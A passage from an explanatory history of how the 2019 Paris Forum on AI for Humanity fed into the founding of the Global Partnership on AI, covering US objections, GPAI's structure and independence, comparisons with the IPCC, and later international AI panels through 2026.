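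The book has similar proportions. The chapters on data, work and bias total 42 pages, while Russell has about four pages on beneficial AI. He quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control eventually. Maclure and Russell return to Turing's prediction at the end of their chapter and add a less dramatic danger, that people who leave everything to AI will lose the incentive to learn and pass on what earlier generations knew. Apart from Russell's contributions, the book has little on artificial general intelligence beyond a footnote by Ala-Pietilä and Smuha. However unlikely it may be, they write, a risk of that size calls for "a common global stance and vigilance".

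This balance was understandable in 2019, when biased software was already harming people and human-level AI seemed distant to most governments. It was harder to justify for a body meant to look ahead. Russell points out that the great majority of AI researchers in one survey expected human-level AI within the century.

### The recommendations and the position paper

The organisers and participants produced or promised four things:

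- recordings of the plenary sessions
- recommendations for GPAI
- a position paper
- the book of 2021

Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal during the Forum that the recommendations published at its close would serve as the first agenda for GPAI's groups. DFKI reported afterwards that the participants had agreed on the key points of a first position paper. These may be two names for one document. The three points that DFKI lists closely match three of the ten values in the declaration that Canada and France had drafted five months earlier:

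| Points for the position paper, October 2019 | Values in the draft declaration, May 2019 |
|---|---|
| A human-centred and ethical approach to AI, based on human rights | A human-centric and ethical approach, grounded in human rights |
| Growth, innovation and well-being | Innovation, growth and well-being |
| Democratic values, processes and institutions | Democratic values and institutions |

The wording is so close that whoever drafted the points probably had the declaration, or a text based on it, in front of them. Knowing that several hundred experts supported these values would have been useful to GPAI, but the experts had come to help write a programme of work, and nobody could plan a research project from "growth, innovation and well-being". DFKI's list also lacks the declaration's more demanding values, such as openness about data and software and narrower digital divides, although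 the full paper may have included them.

Neither document seems to be publicly available. Braunschweig and Ghallab, who would have known of both, do not mention either one in their preface or introduction to the book. One or both may have circulated privately among the governments negotiating over GPAI, or the organisers may never have finished them.

The nearest published equivalent is a list of questions in the book's preface, which the editors describe as the issues the Forum addressed. They include how to certify and audit AI, how to govern personal data, and how to devote more research to climate, health and education. These questions would have made a reasonable first agenda for GPAI, but by the time the book appeared in 2021, GPAI had already launched and chosen the subjects of its working groups.

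## How did the proposed panel become the Global Partnership on AI?

When the Forum ended, Canada and France still had to win over the United States, which would take on the G7 presidency in January 2020. By then, according to Simonite, every G7 government except the Trump administration supported the project.

### The American objections

Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, explained the refusal to WIRED that month. She worried that the group "could be too heavy-handed", and said it was unethical to hamper AI so much that people would not want to use it. She also expected GPAI to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of experts advising its members on AI policy. More than 40 countries, including the US, had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which Parker did not find too restrictive.

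A government that wanted few rules for AI had some reason to worry that GPAI would be heavy-handed, even though its advice would not be binding and it would have no power over companies. Other governments might still adopt what a prominent group of experts recommended. The OECD's AI principles are not binding either, but the OECD notes that G20 leaders endorsed a version of them in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them.

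Canada and France responded to the concern about duplication by saying that the OECD would partly support GPAI and that they had designed GPAI to complement the OECD's other work on AI. This answered the complaint about bureaucracy better than the complaint about overlap, because two groups of experts can share an office and still do the same work.

Cédric O raised the matter in Washington in December 2019 with Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer. He told WIRED afterwards that there was "a common consensus but for one country". He said he understood the fear of slowing down American companies, but warned that without common rules, western countries could end up with a "Chinese model", in which governments use AI to control the population. This argument was well suited to an administration that was already imposing sanctions on Chinese AI companies, but Parker did not want common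 rules.

### The reversal of May 2020

The US changed its mind five months later. Kratsios explained why in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece on 27 May 2020, excerpted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and was giving people colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to quarantine. The G7's technology ministers would agree the next day to launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries".

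According to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, Kratsios admitted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but he considered this one important as a check on China. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reports that he also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape the United Nations' standards on facial recognition and surveillance.

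O's warning only partly explains why the US joined. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) concluded that the Americans had heeded it, but O had made the same argument in the winter without success. Since then, the pandemic had provided new examples of Chinese surveillance, and the US had obtained limits on what GPAI could do. Kratsios told the Associated Press, as Global Government Forum reported, that he and his colleagues had insisted it "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body". According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the US also supported putting the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD's principles as GPAI's foundation. Parker's two objections had largely been about these points, so the US could join without giving up much.

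Brookings also attributes the new name to the Americans, who supposedly wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change once they had joined. But the G7 leaders had already used the name at Biarritz, nine months before the United States joined. Brookings's chronology is unreliable elsewhere too, as it places the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early. The American delegation may still have asked for the change at Biarritz, in return for letting the leaders' text mention the project at all.

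### The launch

At their meeting on 28 May, the ministers only agreed that GPAI would be launched, although Global Government Forum described the meeting as the formal launch. The founders' own statement, which FCC Singapore reposted, distinguishes the meeting from the launch. According to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), GPAI was established on 15 June 2020.

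GPAI had 15 founding members. Eight were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The others were Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea.

Every government that had expressed interest in May 2019 joined, including Japan, whose vice minister still found the idea unclear in November. Chile and South Africa had endorsed the Biarritz text but did not join, so GPAI began with no members in Africa or South America. Its membership was still somewhat broader geographically than that of the Forum's programme committee, which had nobody working in India, Mexico or Singapore.

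### GPAI's structure

According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the organisation had six parts in its first years:

- a council of ministers or deputy ministers from every member, which set the direction and took the final decisions
- a steering committee of five government and six non-government representatives, which drew up work plans and set up working groups
- a Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary of 100 to 150 experts, who met at least once a year and produced annual reports and recommendations
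- four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, which carried out the projects
- a secretariat at the OECD in Paris, which served the council and the steering committee
- two centres of expertise, which supported the experts

The Montreal centre looked after the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, part of Inria, looked after the other two. Science|Business reported at the launch that Canada would contribute up to C$15 million over five years, while the other 14 members had yet to announce any contribution. The founders also asked the experts to study how AI could help with COVID-19, and a subgroup on responsible AI took on this task.

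The experts were volunteers who paid for their own travel or found someone else to pay. GPAI expected each of them to contribute six to eight hours a month, or about two working weeks a year, so much must have depended on the staff of the centres.

Most of this design predated the Forum and was already in the draft fact sheet of May 2019, including the long name of the experts' plenary. The centres of expertise were the main addition, and they became a weak point. Brookings, in an account that strongly favours the OECD, argues that Canada and France had really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Because the two countries' centres oversaw all the substantive work, other members felt that the work did not belong to them.

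The centres also made it hard to raise money. Governments can easily fund an international organisation, but find it nearly impossible to fund another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had also let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. According to Brookings, the result was frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. By the time of GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members were supposed to fund the secretariat in equal shares.

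### How close did GPAI come to the IPCC?

The table compares the IPCC with GPAI as it worked under those terms. The details on the IPCC's choice of topics and its pace come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

| | IPCC | GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization | Open to countries that endorse the OECD's AI principles, if the ministers admit them |
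| Choice of topics | Governments help to define the questions | Experts propose themes, and ministers approve them |
| Work | Assessing published research | Mainly applied projects, which could include datasets, tools and reviews of research |
| Pace | Six to seven years for each assessment | Yearly work plans and reports |
| Government approval | Governments approve the summaries line by line | Ministers "welcome" and discuss the experts' reports |

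The two bodies were most alike in how they chose topics. In GPAI, the country next in line to chair proposed themes for the following year, based partly on the experts' suggestions, and the ministers made the final choice. Lower-ranking officials from all the members then approved the individual projects.

GPAI's membership rules were much stricter. Applicants had to show that they actively promoted responsible AI and had experts of their own, and the ministers could expel, by a two-thirds vote, a member that acted against the shared values. These rules kept the group like-minded, as the Americans wanted, but China, the country that worried them most, was not a member.

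GPAI's terms reuse the 2018 statement's phrase "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" and also mention "options for adaptation and mitigation". Adaptation and mitigation are the standard names for the two responses to climate change, so the drafters almost certainly consulted the IPCC's rules. But the same document steers GPAI towards applying AI and putting existing principles into practice, and away from developing "high-level AI norms or policy". It also rules out any work on national defence.

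According to Brookings, many experts joined believing they would recommend policy. The American government and some large European ones had insisted from the beginning that policy was their responsibility, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings blames this misunderstanding for the experts' frustration and a "dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts were helping to produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents. This was close to the practical work GPAI was supposed to do.

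Because GPAI's reports did not need government approval, its experts did not have to negotiate every sentence with diplomats. Each publication carried a disclaimer explaining whose views it contained. The experts could also report every year, which matters in AI because a six-year-old assessment would be nearly useless. But ministers did not have to act on what the experts told them.

### Were the experts independent?

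Two months before the Forum, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) called for the proposed panel to be supported and "shielded from undue influence". The Forum's organisers promised that the experts' work would be strictly independent.

GPAI's terms partly fulfilled that promise. Experts served as individuals rather than as representatives of a country or an employer. They did not need to be citizens of a member country, and had to declare that they had no conflicts of interest. Non-government representatives held six of the 11 seats on the first steering committee, but by 2022 governments held an equal number.

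Governments, through their representatives, nevertheless appointed the experts, approved their projects and could dismiss anyone they judged to have acted against the shared values. GPAI first admitted self-nominated experts in 2021, and took only 15. Scientists in the groups were probably free to reach unwelcome conclusions, but a government could try to keep a question it disliked off the programme.

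The IPCC has a similar weakness, since governments also influence the questions it addresses. GPAI had the further problem that its research staff worked for two centres with close ties to the French and Canadian governments.

### Did the Forum shape the working groups?

The editors of the Forum's book match its themes to GPAI's working groups, which would suggest that the experts in Paris supplied GPAI's first agenda. The themes do match fairly well, but most of them were already in the mandate that Canada published in December 2018:

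| GPAI working group | Nearest theme in the 2018 mandate | Nearest session at the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Responsible AI and human rights | Trustworthy AI |
| Data governance | Data collection and access; data control and privacy | Data governance |
| Future of work | Future of work | Future of work |
| Innovation and commercialisation | Acceptance and adoption of AI | None |

A better test is where the mandate and the Forum differed. The programme committee had added core research and the delegation of decisions to machines, but neither got a working group. Innovation and commercialisation got one despite having had no plenary session in Paris. The draft fact sheet of May 2019 had already named innovation as a possible subject for a group. On this evidence, the governments' earlier plans explain the choice of groups better than the Forum does.

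There was more continuity in the people. Raja Chatila, who had co-chaired the session on trustworthy AI, became co-chair of the Responsible AI group with Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher and deep learning pioneer. The first report for that group, by the non-profit The Future Society, lists 30 experts. At least three of them (Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Genevieve Bell) had been on the Forum's programme committee, as had Stuart Russell, who took part as an observer.

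These appointments could easily have happened without the Forum. Few people were well known for work on the ethics of AI in 2019, and the same people served on many committees. Chatila and Dignum had already served together on the European Commission's expert group. The Forum may have helped its participants get to know one another and the officials planning GPAI, which would be useful but hard to measure.

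The group's co-chairs wanted to identify practical projects before GPAI's first plenary in December 2020, so they asked The Future Society to survey the field. In two months, its staff catalogued 214 initiatives on responsible AI and examined 30 in detail. One of the 30 was AI Commons, which had held its own workshop at the Forum. But the need for such a survey a year later suggests that the Forum had not given the group a usable agenda.

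The Future Society recommended committees on four subjects: social media, education, drug discovery and open science, and climate change and biodiversity. The last three are similar to the subjects of the Forum's session on global challenges, which Russell had co-chaired. This may be a coincidence, because the report set its priorities using the United Nations' development goals, and anyone who did so would be likely to choose health, education and the climate. The committees would also have advised governments on the scientific consensus, which would have made GPAI more like the IPCC than its projects did.

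The Forum's influence is easier to find in GPAI's project on data trusts than in its overall programme. The chairs of the Forum's session on data governance had proposed data trusts before GPAI took them up.

The sponsors described the Forum's role in different ways. In their launch statement, the founders wrote only that experts had discussed "possible priority topics" there. Macron went further in December 2020, thanking the experts who had "immediately set to work" after meeting in Paris. His description was generous, since GPAI's working groups did not yet exist during the eight months between the Forum and the launch.

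### GPAI since 2020, and the later panels

GPAI had grown to 29 members by 2024, but the agreement for the OECD to host its secretariat had expired and talks on a new one had failed, according to GPAI (2024). Its members chose to merge GPAI with the OECD's work on AI, and the OECD (2024) announced the new partnership of 44 countries in New Delhi that July. Government delegates must now approve by consensus anything that appears under GPAI's name, so the experts have less freedom.

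GPAI has since expanded to 46 countries and the European Union, with more than 500 experts and a third centre in Tokyo, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, although it probably could not have signed the 2019 draft declaration, which included a commitment to a free press. The OECD still lists the US as a member, even though Kratsios told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

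Two later projects are closer to the original idea of an "IPCC of AI". The first was the International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel that the British government convened. It assesses what scientists know about general-purpose AI and its risks but does not run projects. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) quotes its finding that developers "still understand little" about how their models operate.

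The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region of the world and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers subjects from the economy to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A week after the report came out, Dignum and four co-authors argued in an article that it did not establish the panel's independence.
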